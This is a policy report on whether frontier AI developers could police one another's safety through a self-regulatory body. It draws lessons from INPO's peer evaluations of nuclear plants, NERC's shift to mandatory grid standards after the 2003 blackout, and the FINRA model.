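# Industry self-regulatory organizations as models for frontier AI: lessons from nuclear power, the electric grid and securities

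## What a self-regulatory organization is and why firms would join one

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a body that an industry runs or funds to set rules for its firms and to check or enforce compliance. American nuclear utilities have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), power companies have the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and stockbrokers have the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In 2026 several proposals for a similar body for artificial intelligence appeared. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called in July for one modeled on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop another, according to legal researcher Mark Thomas in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). In September OpenAI said it was working on a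 standards body with its rivals, a plan that The Straits Times (2026) also traced to the FINRA model in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

This report examines whether AI companies can police one another's safety as reactor operators, grid companies and brokers do. It covers frontier AI models, which companies train at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, and three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and dangerous behavior by AI systems acting on their own. The list of risks comes from *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), which leaves job losses and copyright to other institutions.

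### Three degrees of self-regulation

Definitions of self-regulation differ mostly in how much government involvement they allow. Management researchers often use one that Bowen (2019) repeats from earlier work, "the voluntary association of firms to control their collective behaviour". FINRA fits that definition poorly because brokers have to join. Some lawyers instead make government involvement a requirement. Hammond (2016), in *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, reserves the term for industry bodies that issue binding law under a federal agency's oversight, which excludes INPO. The broader definition above covers all three bodies, but it groups together arrangements with very different powers.

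*Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the economics, provides two scales that help separate types of self-regulation. One measures independence from government, from rules private to a group of firms to rules that need approval from a minister or public authority. The other measures legal force. It runs from standards that firms may ignore, to norms that the group backs with ostracism, to codes that apply unless a firm can show it met the goal another way, to formally binding rules. Three positions on these scales matter here.

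In a *voluntary club*, firms agree on rules among themselves, and a rule-breaker faces at worst the others' displeasure or the loss of membership. Ogus cites studies of diamond traders as an example and reports that such informal control generally needs a group small enough for members to keep meeting face to face, with power spread widely among them.

The rules of a *private body backed by a regulator's threat* have no more legal force than the club's, but a government agency has its own powers over the same firms and could use them if the industry body failed.

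A *supervised SRO* has legal force of its own. Thomas lists its main features as compulsory membership, industry funding, and a government agency that can direct or veto its actions. Firms can appeal its decisions to the agency and then to a federal court. Hammond finds that Congress designs nearly all such schemes by statute and tends to do so after a crisis, when a quick and politically easy answer is most appealing. These schemes also save the government money, because agencies would need far more staff and funding to do the SROs' work themselves.

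Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body, in 1979 after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes its role as separate from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which holds the legal power over plant safety. Membership in INPO is voluntary, yet every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

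NERC began in 1968 as a voluntary organization that relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to PJM Interconnection's *NERC and Reliability*. It became a supervised SRO after the major blackout of August 2003. Congress called for mandatory standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC the next year to write and enforce them, according to FERC's *Reliability Explainer*.

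FINRA is also a supervised SRO, a type that dates to the New Deal and the stock market crash of 1929. The Cato Institute describes an arrangement in which members helped write the rules, inspect firms and expel offenders, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviewed the rules and kept authority over the more important decisions.

### Why no firm spends alone

A hypothetical industry of ten firms shows why a firm would pay for a body that can punish it. Each firm has a 2% risk of a serious accident every year and can cut that risk to 1% by spending 6 a year (in, say, millions of dollars). An accident costs the firm that has it 300. It also costs each of the other nine firms 50, because customers lose confidence and governments clamp down on the whole industry.

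By spending, a firm lowers its own expected loss by 1% of 300, which is 3 a year. It pays 6 for this, so it does not spend. But an accident costs the ten firms together

$$300 + 9 \times 50 = 750,$$

and 1% of 750 is 7.5, which is more than 6. Every firm therefore turns down a measure that would leave the group 1.5 better off.

The table gives one firm's average yearly cost in each situation. The cost is the sum of the firm's safety spending and its losses from its own and other firms' accidents.

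| | The other nine spend | The other nine do not spend |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm spends** | 13.5 | 18 |
| **This firm does not spend** | 10.5 | 15 |

Whatever the others do, the firm is better off by 3 if it does not spend. All ten firms reason the same way, so each pays 15, when each would have paid 13.5 if they had all spent. The tempting position, at the bottom left, is that of a *free rider*, a firm that gains from the others' safety spending without paying its share. It pays 10.5, while each of the nine firms that do spend pays 14.

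The numbers are made up, but the nuclear industry gives much the same account of itself. INPO writes that utilities committed to it because they recognized that the actions of any one of them affect them all. Camacho gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which halted an expected nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to give up nuclear power. Sellers also share a reputation when customers cannot judge their goods or services before buying. Ogus explains that each seller can save money by lowering quality, but the damage falls on the good name of all of them, so their association has a motive to enforce its standards.

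Thomas sees the same trap in AI. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety tests before release. For these companies, taking care largely means delay, which loses them customers and perhaps investors. This fits the 6 on the left-hand side of the calculation quite well. The 50 is more doubtful, because an accident at one AI developer might frighten the public away from all of them, or it might send that developer's customers to its rivals.

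### How a penalty changes the choice

Now suppose the ten firms set up a body that fines any member it catches skipping the spending. Skipping saves a firm 3, so an expected penalty above 3 makes spending the cheaper choice. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the body finds the breach. If it finds every breach, a fine of just over 3 is enough. If it finds only half of them, the fine must exceed 6, and if it finds one in ten, 30.

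A firm can sensibly vote for such a body even though it may be fined itself. It gives up the chance to free ride, but so do nine other firms, which lowers its yearly cost from 15 to 13.5. This is the respectable economic case for joining, and it holds only if the body costs less than 1.5 per firm to run.

The firms can sometimes manage without fines. Suppose that all ten spend on safety, and that each will stop as soon as it catches another cheating. A firm that cheats gains 3 in the first year. Once the others find out and stop, it pays 15 a year instead of the 13.5 it paid before it cheated, so two years of higher costs cancel the gain. This kind of reciprocity holds a voluntary club together, but it depends on discovering cheating quickly. A firm that cheats unnoticed for four years gains 12, which takes eight years to cancel. The threat is also clumsy, because punishing one member this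 way makes the whole industry less safe.

Firms have other reasons to join, some of them less creditable. They may hope to prevent stricter government rules, or they may want rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Ogus reviews considerable evidence that licensed professions have used self-regulation to keep their earnings up. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, argues that credible self-regulation can be economically rational for frontier AI firms and treats antitrust law as the main limit on what those firms may do together.

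The members' calculations also leave out harm to people outside the industry. Suppose a further measure also costs each firm 6 a year and cuts its risk of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The group saves 0.5% of 750, or 3.75, which is less than 6, so the members would vote the measure down. If each accident also does 1,000 of damage to the public, the full saving is 0.5% of 1,750, or 8.75, which is more than the measure costs. An industry body left to itself would still stop at the level of safety that pays its members. This matters a great deal for catastrophic risks from AI, because most of the harm would probably fall on people who own no share of any AI company.

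### What the body needs

An effective self-regulatory body must inspect its members, because the size of the fine needed to deter a firm depends on how many breaches are found. People in the industry know the work, so they can gather information at lower cost than a government office can, which Ogus counts among the main arguments for letting them do the inspecting. One common form of inspection is peer review, in which the inspection team includes staff from other firms in the industry.

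Inspectors then need *comparable measurement*, which accident records can't provide because accidents are too rare. A firm with a 2% yearly risk of an accident has an 82% chance of avoiding one for ten years, and a firm with a 1% risk has a 90% chance. A decade without an accident is therefore almost no evidence of which firm has been spending on safety. The body has to count events that are more common than disasters and related to the chance of one, and it has to define them the same way for every firm. These counts are called performance indicators. One indicator for reactors is the number of automatic emergency shutdowns. By INPO's figures, the typical American plant had six a year in the early 1980s, which is often enough to compare plants.

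Sanctions are hard for a voluntary self-regulatory organization (SRO) to enforce because a member can resign instead of paying a fine, so no fine can exceed what membership is worth to the firm. Expulsion, too, is a weak threat if the firm places little value on membership. Hammond cites an argument that the power to expel is FINRA's most important disciplinary tool, but that it works only while the SRO covers so much of the market that an expelled firm has nowhere else to trade. Access to insurance can also make membership valuable. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit a utility's ability to obtain insurance.

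Wide membership matters for the payoffs as well as for the threat. If only some of the ten firms agree to spend, each member pays 6, saves 3 on its own accidents, and saves 0.5 for every other member that has become safer. With seven members, each breaks even. Members gain only when there are at least eight of them, and with eight, the two firms outside each gain 4 a year without spending anything. The nuclear industry has begun to face a version of this problem. Camacho found several reactor startups reluctant to join INPO in April 2026. One of them, Aalo Atomics, said through an adviser that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. TerraPower, another advanced reactor company, joined that July (Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026)).

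*Legal authority* deals with both resignation and outsiders, since a statute can oblige every firm to obey the body and pay its fines. A NERC standard becomes legally enforceable once FERC approves it. FERC can also approve, change or send back a penalty that NERC proposes, or bring a case itself. AI developers have no body with this authority so far. Their existing association, the Frontier Model Forum, included every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI in April 2026, but Thomas points out that it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to launch their new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. On the scale above, SAFA would start as a voluntary club, unless the plans in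 Washington are serious enough to count as a regulator's threat.

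## How nuclear operators inspect and rate one another

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. The Kemeny Commission wanted a new federal regulator with strict standards, but it did not think this would be enough, because a plant can meet every government rule and still be unsafe. It wrote that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence".

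The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, asked the industry for a program of safety standards, with independent evaluations of how well companies met them. It also wanted someone to collect operating experience from every nuclear plant and pass it on quickly, because the operators at Three Mile Island had never been told the lesson of a similar failure in Ohio. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant there, much as one later did at Three Mile Island.

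The Kemeny Commission suggested that the "recently created" INPO might run the evaluations, so the utilities had evidently started setting it up before the commission reported in October. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling dates INPO's creation to that December. That commission investigated the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico and studied INPO closely because it wanted something similar for offshore drilling.

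### An evaluation from start to finish

INPO evaluates each American plant about every two years. The oil spill commission reported in 2011 that a team usually had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors and a third were utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility under review. INPO matched industry salaries so that its own inspectors would know at least as much as the people they inspected. INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, testified that the reviews had drawn on some 13,000 experts by 2010, World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Utilities that lend employees also benefit, because those employees bring back better practices from the plants they visit.

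An INPO evaluation took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks on data the plant had sent in advance, two weeks at the site, a week writing up its findings and perhaps another reviewing them with INPO's president. At the site, it examined operations, maintenance and engineering, and watched control room crews handle simulated problems and, if the timing allowed, the reactor start up or shut down. It also judged matters that cut across departments, such as training and how well the plant corrected its own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to get into the habit of ticking boxes.

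Field notes from December 1985 on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania illustrate what evaluators write down. The president of the utility that ran the plant later sent them to the NRC (Austin 1988). Each sheet starts with a performance objective, followed by a finding and a recommendation. One objective is that managers should monitor station activities in order to improve them. The evaluator found that managers took too little part in day-to-day monitoring and coaching, noted a similar finding from 1984, and recommended that they often go and watch the work. A government inspector would have trouble citing weak coaching as a violation.

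The team then presents its results to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. Before the Peach Bottom meeting in January 1986, INPO's president, Zack Pate, mailed the chief executive extracts from the evaluators' observations, with the recurring problems marked in the margin. Pate also asked to meet him privately afterwards to discuss the overall assessment. INPO leaves some criticism out of the written report. After the 1984 evaluation, it handed over a separate note of "subjective" comments, including one that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront people over poor work.

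The written report is confidential. It lists "areas for improvement", the plant responds with the actions it plans to take, and INPO follows up. According to the oil spill commission, INPO posts lessons of wider interest on a private website without naming the plant. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and it notifies the agency if it finds serious problems at a particular plant. The utilities' mutual insurer also sees the ratings and considers them when setting premiums.

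INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011 about 40% of plants had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

INPO announces the grades at a conference it holds for chief executives, usually in November. INPO's president took only the heads of the 26 utilities into a private room and told them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive described the effect as "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". At dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1 and congratulated them in front of all the guests. A former chief nuclear officer compared this to winning an Academy Award.

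### Training and the sharing of experience

INPO also accredits the utilities' training programs. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that this is the only part of its work directly tied to NRC regulation. A separate board makes the decisions. It has 16 to 24 members from the nuclear industry, universities and non-nuclear industrial training, along with people the NRC nominates. Five of them hear each case, and three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities, which gives outsiders a majority that they do not have on an evaluation team. The panel decides every six years whether to renew a program's accreditation, and it can also put a program on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC checks each year that the process still meets the intent of its training rule.

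Members send INPO detailed accounts of equipment failures and human errors. INPO looks for patterns in them and issues event reports with recommendations. The most important of these set new standards, according to INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). In 2014, for instance, INPO saw a rise in significant engineering events and issued a report on how engineers should handle risk. INPO writes that engineering performance began to improve immediately, but it gives no figures there.

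A warning helps only if the plant that receives it acts on it. In March 1986, operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Pate went to Philadelphia the next month to complain that the utility had not trained its operators on similar earlier events at other plants.

### Why executives cared about the grade

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives the classic explanation, which is that each utility's fate depends on the others. INPO also cites this shared fate as the utilities' reason for committing to the organization. Industry officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "independent barony". Afterwards, they had a common enemy in the unsafe utilities among them.

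Rees calls the result communitarian regulation. The companies came to share an "industrial morality", his term for a set of ideas about how a responsible nuclear operator behaves, and they held one another to it.

This pressure was hard to ignore for several reasons. The evaluators included working plant staff, so an executive could not easily dismiss them as bureaucrats who had never run a reactor. His peers heard the grade, and some of them sat on INPO's board. The oil spill commission reports that they might also lend staff to a struggling plant. It insists that the closed meeting was not intended to shame anyone, though the meeting probably did.

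Most utilities in the 1980s sold electricity in separate territories, so a company that lent a good engineer to another was not strengthening a rival. INPO's chapter for the NRC acknowledges that some utilities now compete but maintains that they still value sharing. INPO also expects members not to use its information for competitive advantage. AI developers would start from a much harder position because they already compete for the same customers and researchers.

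The method depends above all on executives caring what their peers think of them. For several years, the leaders of Philadelphia Electric do not seem to have cared enough.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, south of Lancaster. Both INPO and the NRC warned the company repeatedly before the NRC closed the plant. The table combines Pate's chronology, from the papers Austin sent to the NRC, with the NRC's account in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

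| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and tells the chief executive | |
| June 1985 | | Inspector sees a reactor operator apparently asleep |
| December 1985 | Evaluates the plant ahead of schedule and rates it 5 | |
| April 1986 | Sends a team to check progress | |
| June 1986 | | Criticizes management and proposes a fine |
| October 1986 | Evaluates ahead of schedule again and rates the plant 4 | |
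| November 1986 | Presents its findings to the chief executive | Chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Hears that operators sleep on duty and orders a shutdown |

The company responded to these warnings with an improvement program in 1985 and a larger one in 1986, and it put the manager of its better-run Limerick plant in charge of both sites. In late 1986 it hired six engineers from General Electric to sit with the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. According to Pate, the engineers told the company's management what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC. On March 24, 1987, the agency received word that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down.

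The company's investigators then heard allegations that essentially every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. People described video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep. INPO had no legal power to demand the interviews. The company turned down INPO's first request in December 1987, and Pate had to argue at length with the chief operating officer before an INPO manager could read them at the company's headquarters.

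Later accounts give INPO more credit than the documents of the time support. The oil spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but the NRC attributes its order to the information about sleeping operators, and Pate himself traces that information to the General Electric engineers. His chronology includes no case of an INPO team finding an operator asleep before the shutdown. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision but missed the sleeping operators, its most alarming symptom. The commission also states that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after it got one.

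Peer pressure alone had more than two years to work at Peach Bottom, and it led to improvement programs, but the plant improved little. Government measures milder than a shutdown did no better. The NRC's $200,000 fine in June 1986 was the fourth over staff errors, and the private meeting with the agency's chairman made no visible difference either. The shutdown order was different because the company could not run either reactor again until the NRC had approved a plan to fix the problems.

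INPO became bolder once the plant was closed. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company had not changed its basic approach to running nuclear plants and probably would not. INPO rated the plant 5 again after an evaluation in September. In October the NRC suspended its review of the company's first recovery plan, partly because the plan did not address the company's failure to find its own problems. Later that month the chief executive asked an INPO team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

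On January 11, 1988, Pate sent the board committee a twelve-page letter, with copies for every director. He called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but blamed headquarters. The company had removed operators, shift supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, he wrote, while nobody in the corporate organization appeared to have faced any consequences. INPO normally keeps its criticism private, but Pate asked the company to give the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the most senior officials of the NRC, all of whom could hurt the company.

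Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". Four days later the company announced his early retirement, which the NRC recorded as a response to INPO's letter. In March the company named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and announced that its chairman and chief executive, James Everett, would retire, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update*. Everett left the board that October, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. NRC staff accepted a revised restart plan the same month.

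The letter clearly had an effect, and it was directed at more senior people than the company's own disciplinary measures had been. But both reactors had already been shut down for nine months when it arrived. INPO had sent its earlier letters while the plant was still running, and it is hard to believe that the president would have lost his job over this one if that had still been the case.

Ellis's testimony may be better evidence for peer pressure than Peach Bottom. Ellis said that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded several companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed specific safety problems. But World Nuclear News does not name the plants, so readers cannot check how much of the persuading INPO did and how much the NRC did.

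### Secrecy and the hole at Davis-Besse

INPO does not publish its grades, so people who live near a reactor cannot look up its grade, and researchers cannot test whether poor grades predict trouble. Pate's letter was headed "private and confidential", and the public copy bears the stamp of a freedom of information request. The oil spill commission notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigor and skepticism. The group has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for its services.

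INPO treats confidentiality as a duty of membership. In its chapter for the NRC, it lists plant-specific evaluation results, the performance of individual employees and power market data as too private to share, and it tells members to avoid using INPO documents in lawsuits. There is a good practical argument for this, since plant managers will tell evaluators less if they expect to be quoted in a newspaper or a courtroom. The public can still read the NRC's own inspection findings, but confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to see when an INPO evaluation was careless.

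Critics can point to Davis-Besse, where workers found in March 2002 that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel head of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's pressurized cooling water. The corrosion had taken years, and INPO evaluated plants about every two years, so at least one of its teams had very probably visited while the hole was growing. The government's inspectors had also missed it, and the NRC had let the plant run several weeks past the date by which it had wanted plants of this kind inspected.

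The failure at Davis-Besse differed from the one at Peach Bottom, where INPO recognized that something was badly wrong but could not get the company to fix it. Two years of pressure would have been plenty at Davis-Besse, since the repair only required replacing a part, but nobody followed up on the rust and acid deposits that the leak left behind. Evaluators who spend two weeks at a site depend heavily on what its staff have noticed and written down.

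INPO responded mainly by paying more attention to whether staff put safety ahead of production. In November 2004 it issued *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, and in 2012 it replaced this with a longer list of traits it developed with the NRC and the World Association of Nuclear Operators. INPO expects its teams to review safety culture throughout an evaluation and to discuss it with the chief executive at the exit meeting. The focus on culture makes sense because people had explained away the signs of a leak, but attitudes are harder for evaluators to grade than physical problems such as rust are to find.

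### INPO now

In 2014 INPO began monitoring plants continuously to address the long gap between visits, a process it explains in its chapter for the NRC. Each monitoring leader follows about six plants, using data the plants submit and what INPO's staff see on visits. Twice a quarter, all the leaders compare their findings and each American plant gets a summary of its performance. If a plant's performance seems to be declining, its monitoring leader first raises this with the plant's managers. If performance drops sharply, INPO can assign the plant to a recovery group that visits more often and relies more on direct observation.

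Place told Gallier that INPO sorts plants into four monitoring categories. In January 2026, just under 70% of plants were in the category that needs the least attention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030. Because INPO both defines the categories and assigns plants to them, the figure is better evidence of INPO's priorities than of the industry's safety.

INPO still conducts full evaluations about every two years. It now evaluates against written objectives in 15 areas, and each evaluation still ends in a numerical assessment. INPO has about 305 permanent employees and roughly 70 on loan, and it expected utilities to provide another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Members' dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million.

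If a member ignores INPO or cannot fix a serious safety problem, INPO's policy is for its chief executive to approach the member's chief executive, and then the member's board if necessary. If this fails, INPO may suspend the company's membership. These steps are close to what Pate did in the 1980s, and they still do not include a fine or the power to close a plant.

INPO will also have to adapt its methods to companies with more to keep secret from one another. Reactor startups want to protect their designs from competitors, and Place said that INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of them just so that they could talk.

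### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

Operators around the world responded to the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, by forming the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), much as American operators had formed INPO after Three Mile Island about ten years earlier. WANO works through regional centers and sends teams of peers to review its members' plants. INPO runs the center in Atlanta, which covers the United States, Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and some plants in China. An INPO evaluation of an American plant also counts as its WANO review.

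Place told Gallier that INPO does exactly the same work at Koeberg in South Africa as at Byron in Illinois. But if the evaluators at Byron find a serious problem, they can take it to the NRC, which can shut the plant. WANO as a whole has no single government backing its reviews. Its members answer to many national regulators, some much stronger than others.

WANO has also moved more slowly than INPO. Place described INPO as better staffed and further along in its methods, and in early 2026 INPO was still helping WANO adopt a version of continuous monitoring. National politics also hampers WANO. INPO reports in its chapter for the NRC that American export controls have reduced what it can share with WANO in recent years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several utilities left WANO's Moscow center for the one in Paris, which suddenly had many more plants to look after.

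## How grid reliability rules became mandatory

NERC's rules for the electric grid were voluntary for 39 years, but since June 2007, companies that break them have faced fines. INPO never went through such a change, so NERC is a rare case where voluntary and mandatory rules can be compared in the same industry.

### A council without powers

On November 9, 1965, a protective relay in Ontario disconnected one of five lines carrying power north toward Toronto. The line's operators did not know that the relay was set to act when the line carried more than 375 megawatts. The power shifted instantly to the other four lines, which all shut off within 2.5 seconds. The surges that followed cut power to 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States, some for 13 hours, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

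Utilities founded NERC in June 1968 in response. Its most important operating rule, N-1, requires a company to run its part of the grid so that the loss of any single line or generator will not bring down the rest. After such a loss, operators had 30 minutes to get the system ready for the next one. The rule costs money because a company has to leave some capacity unused.

Utilities could afford to follow rules like this while they had little competition. The Task Force describes the older industry as a small set of knowledgeable companies with spare transmission capacity, predictable power flows and little incentive to skimp on reliability. Most of them could also pass the cost of reliability on to customers who had no other supplier. In the earlier ten-firm example, a firm saved 3 a year by skipping its safety spending, but a monopoly that bills its customers for that spending saves much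 less by skipping it.

Even then the voluntary rules worked only moderately well. New York City lost power in 1977, and two large blackouts hit the West in the summer of 1996. Lines that sagged into trees contributed to all three. After the 1977 blackout, Congress allowed the federal government to propose voluntary standards, but it never did, according to a NERC history of the standards.

In the 1990s, Congress and FERC opened the wholesale electricity market to competition. More companies traded power across the grid, some with little experience of running one, and they used lines closer to their limits. Utilities became less willing to pay for reliability that brought in no revenue. These problems were known by 2003. The Task Force cites three federal reports from 1998 to 2002 on the weakness of voluntary compliance, and NERC itself wanted mandatory rules backed by FERC.

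### August 14, 2003

The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The afternoon was hot, but not unusually so. Investigators later calculated that at 3:05 p.m. the grid there could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the one that happened next.

The software that warned FirstEnergy's operators of changes on the grid had already stalled at about 2:14 p.m. The operators were not alerted to the failure and took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. The main server failed at 2:41, and the backup server that took over the stalled program failed 13 minutes later. The company's computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08, but this did not restore the alarms, and the staff did not check with the control room whether they were working.

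Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines shut off after touching trees that had grown too tall. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits, so none was overloaded. A tree-trimming crew nearby saw the second line make contact. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, which heated up and sagged lower.

American Electric Power, the utility to the south, phoned FirstEnergy at 2:32 to report that a line the two companies shared had briefly shut off. The FirstEnergy operator had no matching alarm and dismissed the report. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which was supposed to monitor the whole region, was having trouble with its own computer model of the grid. The model did not show that another Ohio line, outside MISO's area, had hit a tree at 2:02.

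FirstEnergy could still have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, a little over a fifth of what the area was using. It had no automatic system for doing this, and its operators did not understand how serious the situation was. At 4:05:57 an overloaded line called Sammis-Star shut off, and after that nobody could have stopped the cascade. Relays elsewhere responded to the surges as they would to short circuits and disconnected more lines. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units had shut down. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the American cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

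*Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*, in the trade magazine ENR, reported that NERC's president, Michehl Gent, thought either somebody had broken the rules or the industry had the wrong ones. It turned out that rules had been broken and that the industry also had the wrong ones.

NERC identified seven violations of its standards, four of them by FirstEnergy. The company failed to return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, warn its neighbors, use its tools for predicting the effect of further failures, and give its operators adequate monitoring equipment. MISO used out-of-date data to monitor the grid in real time and did not alert other coordinators. MISO and its eastern neighbor, PJM, also lacked a joint procedure for handling problems near their shared boundary.

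But NERC had no standard for trimming trees. FirstEnergy trimmed along its lines on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry. Consultants to the Task Force judged its practices about average but concluded that the average was not good enough. Peer pressure would have done little here, because a comparison with its peers would not have shown FirstEnergy that its practices were inadequate.

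NERC's audits did not make up for its weak rules. Regional councils carried them out with varying thoroughness, and a company that failed one did not have to fix anything. NERC also had no reliable way to check whether anyone followed the recommendations made after earlier blackouts. The Task Force put much of the blame on NERC's members, who drafted the standards and voted on them. NERC and others had known that some standards were too vague but had been slow to improve them. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations.

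### What Congress changed

Congress made grid reliability rules mandatory in August 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, published in the U.S. Code as *Electric reliability* (2014), FERC may certify only one organization to write and enforce reliability standards. That organization must be independent of the companies it regulates, although they get a fair say in choosing its directors. It must also balance the interests represented on its committees and let the public comment on its standards. Its funding comes from charges that electricity users ultimately pay.

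All users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid must obey the standards, including government-owned and cooperative utilities. NERC registers each organization by the functions it performs, and those functions determine which standards it must meet. The standards also apply in Texas, even though its grid is largely separate and FERC does not regulate most of its electricity market.

Section 215 does not let NERC or FERC order anyone to build a power plant or a transmission line. It also does not cover gas wells and pipelines, even where power plants depend on them for fuel.

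FERC can approve a standard or send it back to NERC (a "remand"), and it can order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter. It cannot write the standard itself, whereas the SEC can amend the rules of the bodies it supervises. When FERC reviews a standard, it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it owes NERC no deference on how the standard affects competition.

In its first major review of the old rules, in March 2007, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had submitted and told NERC to improve 56 of those 83. The approved standards, including one on trees near power lines, became enforceable that June.

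### From request to binding rule

In April 2013, gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. At the time, no mandatory standard required grid companies to protect substations against physical attack. The process that created one illustrates the steps, although it was much faster than usual.

Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard, but FERC ordered this one. On March 7, 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard that would make companies identify and protect their most critical substations. NERC appointed a drafting team of specialists, mostly from the industry, which published a draft for comment and put it to a vote.

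The voters came from ten segments, such as transmission owners, generating companies, large customers and government agencies. A standard needed votes from at least 75% of the people who had signed up for the ballot, and a two-thirds majority. NERC calculated that majority by segment so that the most numerous kind of company could not outvote everyone else. Suppose all ten segments carry equal weight, every generating company votes no, and 75% of the voters in each of the other nine segments vote yes. The result is

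$$\frac{9 \times 0.75 + 0}{10} = 67.5\%,$$

and the standard just passes. If support in the other nine segments is 70%, the result is 63% and the standard fails. One segment cannot block a standard alone, but it needs only moderate doubts elsewhere to succeed.

The physical security standard passed, and NERC's board of independent trustees adopted it in May. NERC shortened the usual comment and voting periods so that it could file the standard with FERC 11 weeks after the order. An ordinary standard takes longer even when little is at stake. In June 2026, for instance, a regional standard in Texas was open for an additional 45 days of comment, with a ballot in the last 15 days, according to Texas RE (2026), the regional body that enforces the standards there.

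FERC approved the physical security standard in November 2014 but objected to the word "widespread." The standard covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, and FERC thought companies might read this too narrowly. FERC could not delete the word itself, so it had to order NERC to propose a change. NERC submitted a version without the word the following year.

Approving a flawed standard and ordering improvements has an advantage over a remand, which leaves companies under the old rule, or under none, while NERC revises the standard. FERC does sometimes remand, as in 2012, when it sent back a planning standard that didn't make clear when a company could plan to cut off customers after a single failure.

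### Audits, fines and results

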